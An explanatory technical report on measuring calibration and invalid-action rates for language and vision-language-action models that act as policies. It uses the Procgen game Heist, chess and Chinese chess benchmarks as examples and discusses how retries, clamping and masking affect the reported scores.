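# Calibration and Invalid-Action Rates as Measures of Models That Output Actions

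## What a model outputs when it acts, and what can be scored

A policy is anything that maps an observation to an action. Researchers now use large language models and related models as policies. The model takes in a screenshot or camera image, often with a written instruction, and outputs a game move, a robot command or a tool call (a request to run a function in another program). Such a policy is usually either a vision-language model (VLM) or a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLM, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes images and text and outputs text. A VLA, such as OpenVLA, which controls robot arms, takes images and an instruction and outputs robot or game actions.

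The usual score for a policy is accuracy, the share of steps at which it picks the right action. Accuracy does not measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a policy assigns to its actions match how often those actions are right. It also does not measure the invalid-action rate, which is how often the policy outputs something that is not a legal action.

Scoring stated probabilities goes back to weather forecasting. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed in the *Monthly Weather Review* that a forecast such as "70% chance of rain" be graded by the squared difference between the probability and what happened. For models that act, this report follows MultiNet, an open-source benchmark project, in reporting a score of this type alongside a count of invalid outputs. MultiNet's first version, released in November 2024, covered robotics tasks, and version 0.2, released in May 2025, moved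 to video games. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported both measures for several models on version 0.2. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) kept both in version 1.0.

### Heist, the running example

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduces Procgen, a set of 16 simple two-dimensional games. A program generates the levels so that a player cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In one of the games, Heist, the player has to steal a gem behind a network of locks in a maze. Each lock has one of three colours and opens only after the player collects the key of that colour. The keys are scattered around the level, and collected keys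 appear in the top right corner of the screen. The observation is a 64 by 64 pixel image.

All Procgen games share 15 actions, but some do nothing in some games. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, applied each action from identical saved positions and found nine distinct effects in Heist. MultiNet's version of Heist also has nine actions, numbered 0 (left and down), 1 (left), 2 (left and up), 3 (down), 4 ("do nothing"), 5 (up), 6 (right and down), 7 (right) and 8 (right and up).

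MultiNet scores a move by comparing it with an expert action, the action that a skilled player took at that step of a recorded game. The experts in version 0.2 were programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), and their recordings came from a public Facebook repository. The recordings appear to be the one million expert transitions that Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) collected from fully trained agents for *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Experts can also be people. For *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), human players recorded games of Heist with a limit of 1,000 steps each, and the researchers kept only the successful games.

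Expert labels also have flaws. When a recorded action fell outside a game's list, Guruprasad and colleagues relabelled it "do nothing". This should do little harm in Heist, where the six surplus buttons have no separate effect by Keshari's count, but in a game with a "fire" button it could mislabel a shot as inaction.

### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model adds each token to the text so far, then computes the next. The reply "7" may need a single token, while a list of nine probabilities needs dozens. The builders of some VLAs give certain tokens a second meaning, such as a small movement of a robot arm, so that the model can output actions the same way it outputs text.

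The model first computes a logit for every token it might output next. A logit is a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding five to every logit doesn't change the probability of any token.

Softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, its probability is

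$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that in some Heist position only three actions have logits high enough to matter: 2 for right, 1 for up and 0 for down. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of right to about 87% without changing the order of the three. The policy can then take the most probable action or sample one according to the probabilities. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, even for an image unlike anything in the training data. Guruprasad and colleagues consider this one reason why models that work token by token often put most of their probability on a single, arbitrary action when the game is unfamiliar.

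### Four forms of output

Suppose the expert moves right, which is action 7. A policy can output the same move in four forms, and the form determines what an evaluator can measure.

Some models give their action as **text to be parsed**. The evaluator asks for an action and extracts it from the reply. In one MultiNet 1.0 prompt for Overcooked, a two-player cooking game with six actions per player, the model must reply with a single number from 0 to 35 that stands for a pair of actions. The equivalent for Heist would be a number from 0 to 8. A short program then searches the reply for a legal action. It accepts "7" and rejects "head for the blue key", even if that is good advice. The reply contains no probability, so calibration can't be tested unless the model's provider also releases the logits.

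An evaluator can instead ask the model to write down a probability for every action. Guruprasad and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their Heist prompt described the goal, listed the nine numbered options and asked for only a list pairing each number with a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1.0. A well-formed reply might give 0.58 to action 7, 0.28 to action 5 and 0.02 to each of the other seven. The evaluator gets both a move and a confidence from this reply. But the model generates these probabilities as text, so they may not match its softmax probabilities. The longer format also gives the model more chances to make an error. MultiNet treats a list that does not add up to 1 as invalid, even if the expert's action has the highest probability.

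**Action tokens with logits.** OpenVLA outputs tokens that stand for positions on a scale from −1 to 1. To have it play Heist, Guruprasad and colleagues limited it to one number per step, rescaled that number to match Procgen's action numbers, and rounded it. They also used the logits to calculate the probability of each game action, adding up the probabilities of all tokens that lead to it. Pi0 FAST, a VLA from another family, also uses tokens. With action tokens, the probabilities come from the computation that produced the action, not from a separate written statement.

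**A continuous vector.** Pi0 Base, a close relative of Pi0 FAST, is a flow-matching policy. It turns random noise, over several steps, into a list of continuous numbers suited to a robot's joints, rather than choosing among tokens. In the MultiNet set-up, it produced 32 numbers in ten steps, and the evaluators kept only the first, rescaled it and rounded it. A result of 6.8 rounds to 7, the expert's move, but 8.7 rounds to 9, which is not an action in Heist. Evaluators can also rescale and round the output of a regression head, a final layer that produces the number directly instead of starting from noise.

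A continuous output has no action logits, so Guruprasad and colleagues gave Pi0 Base no Brier-type score. Rounding the output to an action also makes the result depend on how the actions happen to be numbered. Left is 1 and right is 7, so a value halfway between them becomes 4, "do nothing", which is not a useful compromise between the two.

### What calibration means for an action

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If a well-calibrated policy gives its chosen action a probability of 80% at each of 500 steps, about 400 of those choices will match the expert's. If only 250 match, the policy is overconfident. A calibrated policy's probabilities therefore predict how often it agrees with the expert. Without further evidence, they can't be read as the probability that a move is safe or that the level will end in success.

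A policy can be well calibrated without any skill. If it picks one of Heist's nine actions at random and gives each a probability of one ninth, it will match the expert one time in nine, whatever the expert does. Its confidence is correct on average even though it ignores the screen. Calibration and accuracy therefore need to be reported together.

### Legal, correct, successful

Three questions about a policy's output are easy to run together.

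| Question | Measure | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output a legal action? | Invalid-action rate | The list of actions that the game accepts |
| Is it the expert's action? | Exact match rate; with probabilities, also Brier-type error and calibration | A recorded expert action for each step |
| Does the episode succeed? | Success rate or total reward | A running game |

*Do Multimodal Foundation Models Truly Generalize?* (2026) defines the exact match rate as the share of all steps at which the policy's action equals the expert's, with no partial credit for near misses. If the expert moves right and the policy moves right and up, the step counts as wrong, even though the two actions can have the same effect beside a wall. Walking into a wall is a valid action, so it wastes a step but does not raise the invalid-action rate.

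An evaluator can check offline, from recordings, whether an action is legal and whether it matches the expert's. The policy receives a recorded frame, outputs an action and then receives the next recorded frame, regardless of the action it chose. This requires no live environment, and every model is tested on the same frames. Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Source Software Toolkit & Benchmark Suite for the Evaluation and Adaptation*, describe MultiNet as an offline framework of this kind and plan an interactive version.

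The recordings don't show how the games would have gone if the player had made different moves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a limit of learning from fixed data, and adds that a policy running on its own may reach states the data never covered. Both limits also apply to evaluation. For example, an exact match rate of 95% doesn't determine how often a policy will finish a level that takes 50 steps. If every mismatch were fatal and mismatches occurred independently, the policy would finish about 8% of such levels. If each mismatch added only a step or two, it might finish nearly all of them.

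Measuring success therefore requires running episodes. *EnvGen* (2024) scores Heist by the share of test episodes in which the agent steals the gem, with 100 episodes for each of ten random seeds. Mediratta and colleagues trained policies on recordings but evaluated them by running 100 episodes on levels drawn from a test set.

Keshari's results show that single actions can be a poor guide to how an episode ends. The policies were small networks, trained by reinforcement learning on a limited budget, that output softmax probabilities over the 15 Procgen actions. When they sampled actions from these probabilities, they finished about 29% of Heist levels they had not trained on. When the same networks always took their most probable action, they finished about 5%. Uniformly random play finished about 32%. Keshari did not isolate the cause, but suggests that always taking the top action can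 lock a player into repeating a failed route that random moves would eventually leave. These networks are not language models, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. Still, an exact match rate is normally based on one chosen action per step, and on this evidence it does not reliably predict how many levels a policy will finish.

### Two policies with the same accuracy

Accuracy can leave out a lot, even for an evaluator who cares only about single actions. For example, suppose two invented policies are each tested on 1,000 recorded Heist steps. The hesitant policy always outputs a legal action and gives it a probability of 40%, with the rest spread evenly over the other eight. The certain policy gives 100% to every legal action it outputs, but at 450 of the steps it outputs something that is not a Heist action, such as the number 9.

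| | Hesitant policy | Certain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal outputs | 1,000 | 550 |
| Outputs equal to the expert action | 400 | 400 |
| Exact match rate | 40% | 40% |
| Invalid-action rate | 0% | 45% |
| Confidence in a legal action | 40% | 100% |
| Share of legal outputs that are right | 40% | 73% |

The two policies have the same accuracy but need different repairs. The hesitant policy makes no format errors but picks the wrong move at 600 steps, so stricter instructions about the output would not help it. The certain policy produces invalid outputs at 450 steps and wrong moves at only 150, so restricting it to the nine legal actions might help a lot. It is hard to say how much, because the 73% comes only from steps where its output was legal, and those may have been easier.

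The certain policy is overconfident. It assigns 100% to its 150 wrong moves as well as its 400 right ones, so an operator could not use its probabilities to decide when a person should take over. The hesitant policy's 40% is accurate, and an operator could infer from it that most moves will differ from the expert's. But it is the same at every step, so it doesn't help the operator identify the bad moves either. Which policy would steal more gems depends partly on what the game does at the 450 steps where the certain policy outputs no legal move, and the exact match rate does not measure that.

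## Counting the outputs that are not legal actions

In the last example, the certain policy's 450 invalid outputs appeared as a single figure, which does not show what went wrong. A reply may contain no action, name a move that does not exist in the game, or name a real move that the rules forbid at that moment. These failures have different causes and need different fixes, so an evaluator should count each kind separately.

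### Four checks, in order

The evaluator puts every output through four checks and stops at the first one it fails. Chess supplies most of the examples here. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had language models play through three text commands: `get_current_board`, `get_legal_moves` and `make_move`. For a set-up like theirs, the checks are:

1. Does the output parse? The evaluator's program has to find an action in the reply. "I would bring out a knight" fails.
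2. Does the action exist? `undo_move` looks like a command but is not one of the three. In Heist, the number 9 fails here.
3. Are the values in range? Some actions carry numbers. A robot command of 1.4 fails if the joint accepts only values from −1 to 1.
4. Is the action legal in the current state? `make_move e2e5` is well formed, but a pawn can't advance three squares. Even e2e4, a common first move, is illegal if another piece already stands on e4.

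Each output is counted only under its first failure, so the counts add up to the total. The order also makes sense because nobody can judge whether a move is legal if the reply doesn't contain one.

The first three checks need only a list of actions and their permitted values. The fourth needs the state of the game, so the evaluator has to run the rules. It catches nothing in Heist, because the game accepts all nine actions in every position, but in chess it can catch more than the other three together.

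Some outputs can be counted as invalid for either of two reasons. Pi0 Base's output of 8.7 in Heist, which rounds to 9, is out of range and also matches no existing action. It matters little which count includes it, as long as the evaluator decides beforehand and treats every model the same way. The evaluator should also choose the parser beforehand and use it for every model, because a strict parser rejects moves that a lenient one would read correctly.

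### The rate and its denominator

Let $n_1$ to $n_4$ be the numbers of outputs that fail at each check, and let $N$ be the number of outputs requested. Then

$$\text{invalid-action rate} = 100\% \times \frac{n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4}{N}$$

Suppose an invented policy proposes one move in each of 1,000 recorded chess positions, with these results:

| Result | Outputs | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
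| No move found in the reply | 60 | 6% |
| No such move exists (e2e9, say) | 40 | 4% |
| Value out of range | 0 | 0% |
| Illegal in the current position | 100 | 10% |
| Legal, but not the expert's move | 480 | 48% |
| The expert's move | 320 | 32% |

The invalid-action rate is 20% and the exact match rate is 32%. Accuracy among the 800 valid outputs is 320 divided by 800, or 40%. The exact match rate equals the valid share (80%) times the accuracy among valid outputs (40%).

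The denominator matters for the separate counts too. Illegal moves make up 10% of all outputs, but only 900 outputs reached the fourth check, and 11% of those failed it. The difference is small here, but it becomes large when many outputs fail to parse, because those outputs never reach the fourth check.

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as an output. The count should use the model's raw outputs, before any retry, clamping or masking. An empty reply belongs in $N$ and fails the first check. Timeouts are harder to classify because either the model or the server may be at fault. Kolasani and colleagues excluded games with timeouts when the opponent moved at random, but scored them as losses when the opponent was a chess engine. Either choice is defensible, but a report should state which one it used because the choice changes the result.

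### Accuracy among valid outputs is not a repaired score

If someone repaired the policy's 200 invalid outputs, its score could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the repaired outputs matched the expert, to 52%, if all of them did. It would be 40% only if 40% of the repaired outputs matched.

There is little reason to expect exactly 40%, because the valid outputs are not a random sample. A model is more likely to propose an illegal move in a position it has trouble reading, where it is also less likely to find the best legal move. If the policy matched the expert at only 10% of the repaired steps, its overall score would be 34%.

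In LLM CHESS, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. It lost 60% of them by failing to follow the instructions. It won seven of the 12 games it finished and drew the other five, a score of 79% if a draw counts as half a win. Kolasani and colleagues then combined DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4.1 models, which are weaker at chess reasoning but better at producing the required format. Every game then ran to its natural end, and the score was 62.9%, about twice the 32.3% that DeepSeek-R1 scored alone but well below 79%. The score on finished games was therefore too high an estimate of what repair would achieve, although 12 games are few and the added models may have influenced the moves as well as the format.

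### Format errors and rule errors

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play chess against each other and against simpler programs. They counted parsing errors and illegal moves separately, over all attempts to move. Some models received a list of the legal moves with each position, some did not, and several played both ways. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

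| Model | List of legal moves | Parsing errors | Illegal moves | Legal moves | Illegal share of parsed moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 38.5% | 9.2% | 52.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 67.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% | 41.4% |
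| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% |

A pooled figure would be misleading here because it would make o3 look less reliable than DeepSeek-V3. Without the list, o3 fails at 52.7% of attempts and DeepSeek-V3 at 42.2%. But o3 almost never breaks the rules of chess when the program can read its move, and it had the highest rating of any language model in the competition. DeepSeek-V3 writes its moves in the correct format but breaks the rules, and its rating without the list was slightly below that of a player choosing legal moves at random. A clearer format instruction might fix most of o3's failures but would do almost nothing for DeepSeek-V3.

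The parsing errors also depend on the set-up. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, o3 produced a legal move in 98.0% of 1,000 single positions without the list. In the games, a model could retry five times, so one bad position could add several errors to the count. Retries explain only a little of the difference, though. If o3 had failed at 2% of positions and used up every retry there, errors would have been only about 11% of its attempts. So o3's 51.1% describes how it behaved in those games and is not a good guide to its rate elsewhere.

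In the single-position test, providing a list of legal moves raised GPT-4.1's share of legal moves from 71.6% to 97.5%. It raised the share for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 9.8% to 96.2%. A model with the list only needs to copy a move from it, without working out which moves the rules allow in that position. An invalid-action rate measured with a list is therefore not comparable with one measured without.

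Kolasani and colleagues also found that format was the larger problem, across a wider range of models. Of the mistakes they recorded, 62.1% were replies in which their program could find no command, and 37.9% were illegal moves. These are shares of mistakes, so they don't show how often the models made mistakes. The models could get the legal moves at any time, which probably reduced the number of illegal moves.

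Mistakes of both kinds decided many games. Failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of games for the average non-reasoning model and 24.4% for the average reasoning model. Kolasani and colleagues also ran 30 games for two reasoning models without the command that lists legal moves. Compared with games that used the same board notation but kept the command, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini's fell from 95.0% to 86.7%.

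### Illegal moves in unfamiliar positions

The positions an evaluator chooses can change the invalid-action rate as much as the choice of model. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* with three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate set, a program played ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position and kept only positions absent from the database. For the unfamiliar set, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

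The rules of chess are the same in all three sets, but the models proposed illegal moves far more often when the positions were less familiar. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0.2% of familiar, 8.2% of intermediate and 51.6% of unfamiliar positions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

Reasoning helped a great deal. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's illegal moves rose from 3.0% in familiar positions to 65.0% in unfamiliar ones. With moderate reasoning it made none in the familiar and intermediate sets, and 12.4% in the unfamiliar set. (These GPT-5 figures come from moves written as start and target squares, and the Gemini and Claude figures from standard chess notation.)

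One complication in the comparison is that Claude's 72.0% mixes format errors with rule errors, because Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer without a readable move as illegal. In 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions, Claude reasoned in free text, although the prompt asked only for a short structured answer, and reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Leaving out these truncated answers lowers its rate to 54.3%. Pleiss and colleagues warn that they are "not a random sample", so 54.3% is not what Claude would have scored without the limit. Accuracy among valid outputs has the same selection problem.

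The other complication is check, when a player's king is under attack. The player must deal with the attack at once, which makes most otherwise normal moves illegal. Random placement put the player to move in check in 54.0% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, positions with check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves in the unfamiliar set. Much of the increase therefore comes from one rule that the models often break. But even in positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the intermediate set to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one.

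An evaluator who tests only common positions could report an invalid-action rate near zero for a model that outputs illegal actions half the time in other positions. Reporting the rate separately for each type of position avoids this.

### Games lost through invalid actions

The chess results so far mostly concern single moves. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) measured how often models lost whole games because of invalid actions. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench (October 2026), has 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. Twelve language models played each endgame against a strong engine, three times in each of two settings, which made 8,568 games in total.

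In the sighted setting, the model received the current board and a list of legal moves after every move. It could also try sequences of moves on a copy of the board. In the restricted setting, it saw the board only at the start. After that, it received only a short report of each move and had to track the position itself, without a list of legal moves or a copy of the board to experiment on.

A model forfeited the game if it attempted too many illegal actions in one turn or repeatedly replied without a command. On average, models lost 2.7% of games this way in the sighted setting and 27.6% in the restricted one. The main cause also changed, which the pooled rate does not show. Forfeits from missing commands fell from 105 in the sighted setting to six in the restricted one, while forfeits from illegal actions rose from 12 to 1,178.

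The models also differed widely. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited 93.8% of their restricted games, usually before making a move. Without these two, the average would be about 14%.

A forfeit rate differs from an invalid-action rate because it also depends on whether a model recovers from its errors. In the restricted setting, the game rejected moves in 5.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's commands. Gemini nearly always followed a rejected move with a legal one in the same turn, and it forfeited only 0.3% of its games. Mistral Large 3 recovered from fewer than 5% of its rejected moves.

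Chai and colleagues conclude that forfeits do not track playing strength. The sighted games support this. Qwen 3.7 Max had the third-most wins in them but forfeited 25.5%. Most of those forfeits must have been missing commands, because illegal actions ended only 12 sighted games across all models. DeepSeek V3.2 forfeited none and won 0.3%. In the restricted games, however, where the models had to follow the board on their own, the forfeit rate did separate the strongest models from the rest. The four with the most wins forfeited at most 3.4% each, and the other eight forfeited at least 13.2%.

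The whole rise can't be attributed to the missing board, because the two settings also used different prompts. The restricted prompt described the normal opening position of Chinese chess, even though the first message showed an endgame, so many of the "illegal" moves were reasonable answers to a misleading prompt. Among the first-turn moves that the game rejected in this setting, 70.5% would have been legal from the opening position, compared with 2.6% in the sighted setting.

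The same mismatch affects the results for wins. The average share of games won fell from 4.15% in the sighted setting to 1.82% in the restricted one. To find out why, Chai and colleagues ran a further experiment with the same prompt throughout, testing the two strongest models on positions that each model had already won at least once.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro (20 positions) | GPT-5.5 (21 positions) |
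|---|---|---|
| Games won with board updates and extra commands | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Games won with neither | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Games won in the original restricted setting, same positions | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Rejected share of moves, with both aids | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Rejected share of moves, with neither | 6.9% | 3.6% |

With the right prompt, these models won only slightly less often without the aids, so much of the original fall came from the prompt and feedback. Rejected moves became more common without the aids but remained rare. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise in forfeits the prompt caused, because it left out the weaker models, which produced nearly all the forfeits.

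### Legality and understanding

The main objection to the invalid-action rate is that a legal move is weak evidence of understanding. A program that picks randomly from the legal moves has a rate of zero but no understanding of the game. Some language models play similarly. When Qwen3-8B was given the list of legal moves in ChessArena, it chose a legal one 96.2% of the time. It chose one of the three best moves, as ranked by a strong chess engine, only 13.4% of the time, slightly less often than a random player (14.8%).

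The objection also applies to models that have no list to copy from. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on the routes of New York taxi rides. The models nearly always proposed a valid next turn, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs was incoherent. A model can apparently learn which turn usually comes next without learning how the streets fit together.

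XiangqiBench shows something similar within a game. Single moves that the models tried on the copy of the board were legal 96.3% of the time. Sequences of three or four moves, in which the models also supplied the opponent's replies, were legal throughout only 47.6% of the time, and sequences of five to eight moves only 37.4%. The models had a list of legal moves for the current position but had to work out the later positions themselves. Different models favoured different lengths, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length. Even so, a high rate of legal next moves did not mean that a model could follow the game several moves ahead.

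Pleiss and colleagues make a reasonable case that more illegal moves in strange positions are evidence that a player has not learned the rules. Finding a good move may be harder in a strange position, for people as well as for models. But the procedure for checking whether a move is legal is the same in every position, so a player who has learned the rules should become slower in a strange position without breaking them more often. In an experiment they cite, an unfamiliar notation slowed down human players who had to spot a particular kind of check, but their error rate stayed below 1%. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their own random positions, so the comparison is indirect.

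If they are right, a sharp rise in illegal moves is evidence that a model does not have a firm grasp of the rules. A low rate does not prove that the model has a firm grasp of them, particularly if the positions are common or the prompt includes the answers.

An evaluator can get stronger evidence by asking for more than one move. Liu and colleagues gave models a chess position and a square, and asked which piece stood there and what all its legal moves were. If the square was empty or held a piece of the side not to move, the right answer was that there were no legal moves. Of the moves GPT-4.1 listed, 89.3% were legal, and it found 92.1% of all the legal moves. For Qwen3-8B, which had appeared almost flawless when given the list of legal moves, the figures were 14.1% and 18.8%.

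## Deciding what happens to an invalid output

When a policy outputs 9 in Heist, the evaluator's program has to handle that output before the game can continue. How it does so affects both the policy's behavior and what a reader can learn from the reported rate. The table lists the usual options, with the invalid-action rate an evaluator would get for each by counting only after the repair.

| Option | What the program does | Invalid-action rate after the repair |
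|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | Ends the game or the turn | Same as before |
| Retry | Asks the model again | Only turns that use up every retry count |
| Default action | Plays a fixed legal action, such as "do nothing" | Zero |
| Clamping | Moves an out-of-range number to the nearest permitted value | Zero for range errors |
| Masking | Removes illegal actions before the policy chooses | Zero |
| Grammar constraint | Removes tokens that would break the required format | Zero for format errors; rule errors can remain |
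| Checking code | Tests each proposed action and rejects illegal ones | Depends on how good the code is |

### How small rates compound

Forfeiting the game is the strictest rule. It makes even a low rate costly, because a long game gives the policy many chances to fail. If each output is invalid with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invalid output in $T$ steps is

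$$1-(1-r)^T$$

If 1% of outputs are invalid, the chance of at least one invalid output is 33% over 40 steps and 87% over 200. To keep that chance below 10% over 40 steps, the rate has to stay below about 0.26%.

Retries lower the risk sharply if attempts are independent. With three retries, a policy forfeits a turn only when four attempts in a row fail, which has probability $r^4$.

| Invalid rate per attempt | Retries | Chance of forfeiting a turn | Chance of forfeiting within 40 turns |
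|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 33% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 1 | 4% | 80% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.16% | 6% |
| 20% on average, but clustered | 3 | 7.2% | 95% |

The last row drops the assumption of independence. If the policy fails 92% of the time in one position out of ten and 12% of the time in the rest, its average failure rate is still 20%. But in the hard positions all four attempts fail 72% of the time, so retries help little where the policy fails most often.

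Real retries tend to resemble the last row, because each one concerns the same position and faces the same difficulty. A model that always picks its most probable token will repeat its answer if the prompt has not changed. A misleading prompt also affects every retry. In XiangqiBench's restricted setting, for example, the prompt described the wrong starting position. Chai and colleagues normally allowed three rejected actions per turn. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5, which forfeited nearly all their restricted games, recovered from fewer than 5% of their rejections, while four other models recovered from at least 88%. Low recovery alone doesn't prove that retries are dependent, since a model that fails in almost every position will also fail its retries.

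Retries can work better than independent attempts when the model gets useful feedback. In LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues gave models three attempts per conversation turn and up to ten turns per move. Between turns, a model could request the board or the list of legal moves, so it could retry with more information.

### Game Arena's three rules

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play each other at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. The platform handles invalid outputs differently in each game.

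In chess, the model receives the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If its move is invalid, the program tells the model so and asks for another, without giving a reason. The model has three retries and loses the game if the last one also fails. In poker, it has one retry. After a second illegal action in a row, the program checks for the model (passes without betting) if there is no bet to answer, and folds for it otherwise. In Werewolf, a model that keeps sending unreadable replies forfeits its turn, which the rules always allow.

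The same invalid-action rate therefore hurts a model's results much more in chess than in poker. In chess, a model loses the whole game after four failures in a row. In poker, players start every hand with the same number of chips, so a model that is forced to fold loses only what it had already bet in that hand.

The appendix to *Game Arena* gives the number of chess retries per game. (One caption gives it as retries per turn, but a limit of three per turn rules that out for the higher figures.)

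| Model | Retries per game |
|---|---|
| Best Gemini model | Under 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Usually well below 1 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | More than 5, often more than 10 |

Ten retries in a 40-move game would mean ten invalid outputs in 50 attempts, or 20%. If the attempts were independent, a model with that rate would forfeit about 6% of its games. The true figure is probably higher, because the retries were clustered. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think memorised openings partly explain this. They often saw a model in check propose a move that left its king under attack, a weakness Pleiss and colleagues also found in single positions.

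Because of this clustering, a forfeit rule also affects which positions an evaluator sees. If these games had ended at the first invalid move, the weaker models would have reached fewer of the late positions where they make most of their errors, and their invalid-action rates would probably have looked lower.

Evaluators should tell the model the rule, whatever it is. In the sighted setting of XiangqiBench, Chai and colleagues told models that exceeding the limit on actions would force a move, but the program ended the game instead. This happened in 25 games.

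### Default actions and clamping

Replacing an invalid output with a default action keeps the game going, but it can raise a policy's score for actions the policy didn't choose. The invented "certain policy" from earlier made 400 correct moves, 150 wrong moves and 450 invalid outputs in 1,000 Heist steps. Suppose the evaluator replaces each invalid output with "do nothing", and the expert did nothing at 10% of those steps. The exact match rate rises from 40% to 44.5%. Replacing the invalid outputs with random legal actions, which would match the expert one time in nine, would raise it to 45%. In MultiNet's recordings, "do nothing" may match the expert especially often, because Guruprasad and colleagues also gave that label to expert actions outside a game's list.

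Clamping is more selective, because it changes only the outputs that are out of range. In Heist, OpenVLA's scale from −1 to 1 maps roughly onto actions 0 to 8, with 0 becoming action 4. Without a clamp, 1.3 would convert to 9.2 and round to 9, which is outside that range. The clamp first reduces 1.3 to 1, which becomes action 8, and the policy moves right and up. Every output therefore becomes a legal action, and OpenVLA's invalid-action rate is zero in every game.

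The invalid-action rate is zero because of the decoder, the part of the system that turns the network's output into an action. A program that picks legal moves at random would also have a rate of zero, so the result is not evidence that the network has learned which actions the game accepts.

OpenVLA's other results give little sign of such knowledge. Guruprasad and colleagues report its macro recall, which is the share of the expert's uses of each action that the policy reproduced, averaged over all actions. It was typically between 9% and 12%, while random guessing among nine actions would score 11%. OpenVLA most favoured "do nothing", which is in the middle of its output range.

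Pi0 Base and Pi0 FAST had no clamp, and Pi0 FAST often produced invalid outputs. Guruprasad and colleagues credit the clamp with markedly improving OpenVLA's performance in unfamiliar games. Their comparison can't establish that the clamp caused the improvement, because the models also differ in training and architecture. Clamping Pi0 FAST's outputs too would be a better test, because it would remove the range errors without changing what the network had learned. The change in its exact match rate would then show how much the clamp helped.

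### Masking and the probabilities it leaves

Masking requires a list of the legal actions in the current state. The program replaces the logit of every illegal action with a large negative number, such as −100 million in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research platform for strategy games. Softmax then gives the illegal actions a probability of practically zero and divides the rest among the legal ones.

Researchers often mask during training as well. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking continued to work as the number of invalid actions grew. Penalizing each invalid action, the common alternative, sometimes made it hard for the policy to find even its first reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with training without a mask. Training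 makes an action less likely in visited states where it is illegal. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, the action also becomes less likely in unvisited states where it is legal.

Standard masking gives the policy no training signal about the illegal actions it removes, so the policy may have a high invalid-action rate after the mask is removed. However, *A Closer Look* found that such policies still behaved usefully without the mask.

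Masking also changes what the probabilities mean. Let $\alpha$ be the total probability that the policy originally gave to legal actions. The new probability of a legal action $a$ is

$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a policy gives only 2% of its probability to legal actions, including 1.8% to moving right. Masking multiplies each legal probability by 50, which raises the probability of moving right to 90%. Someone who sees only the 90% can't distinguish this policy from one that gave the move a high probability before masking.

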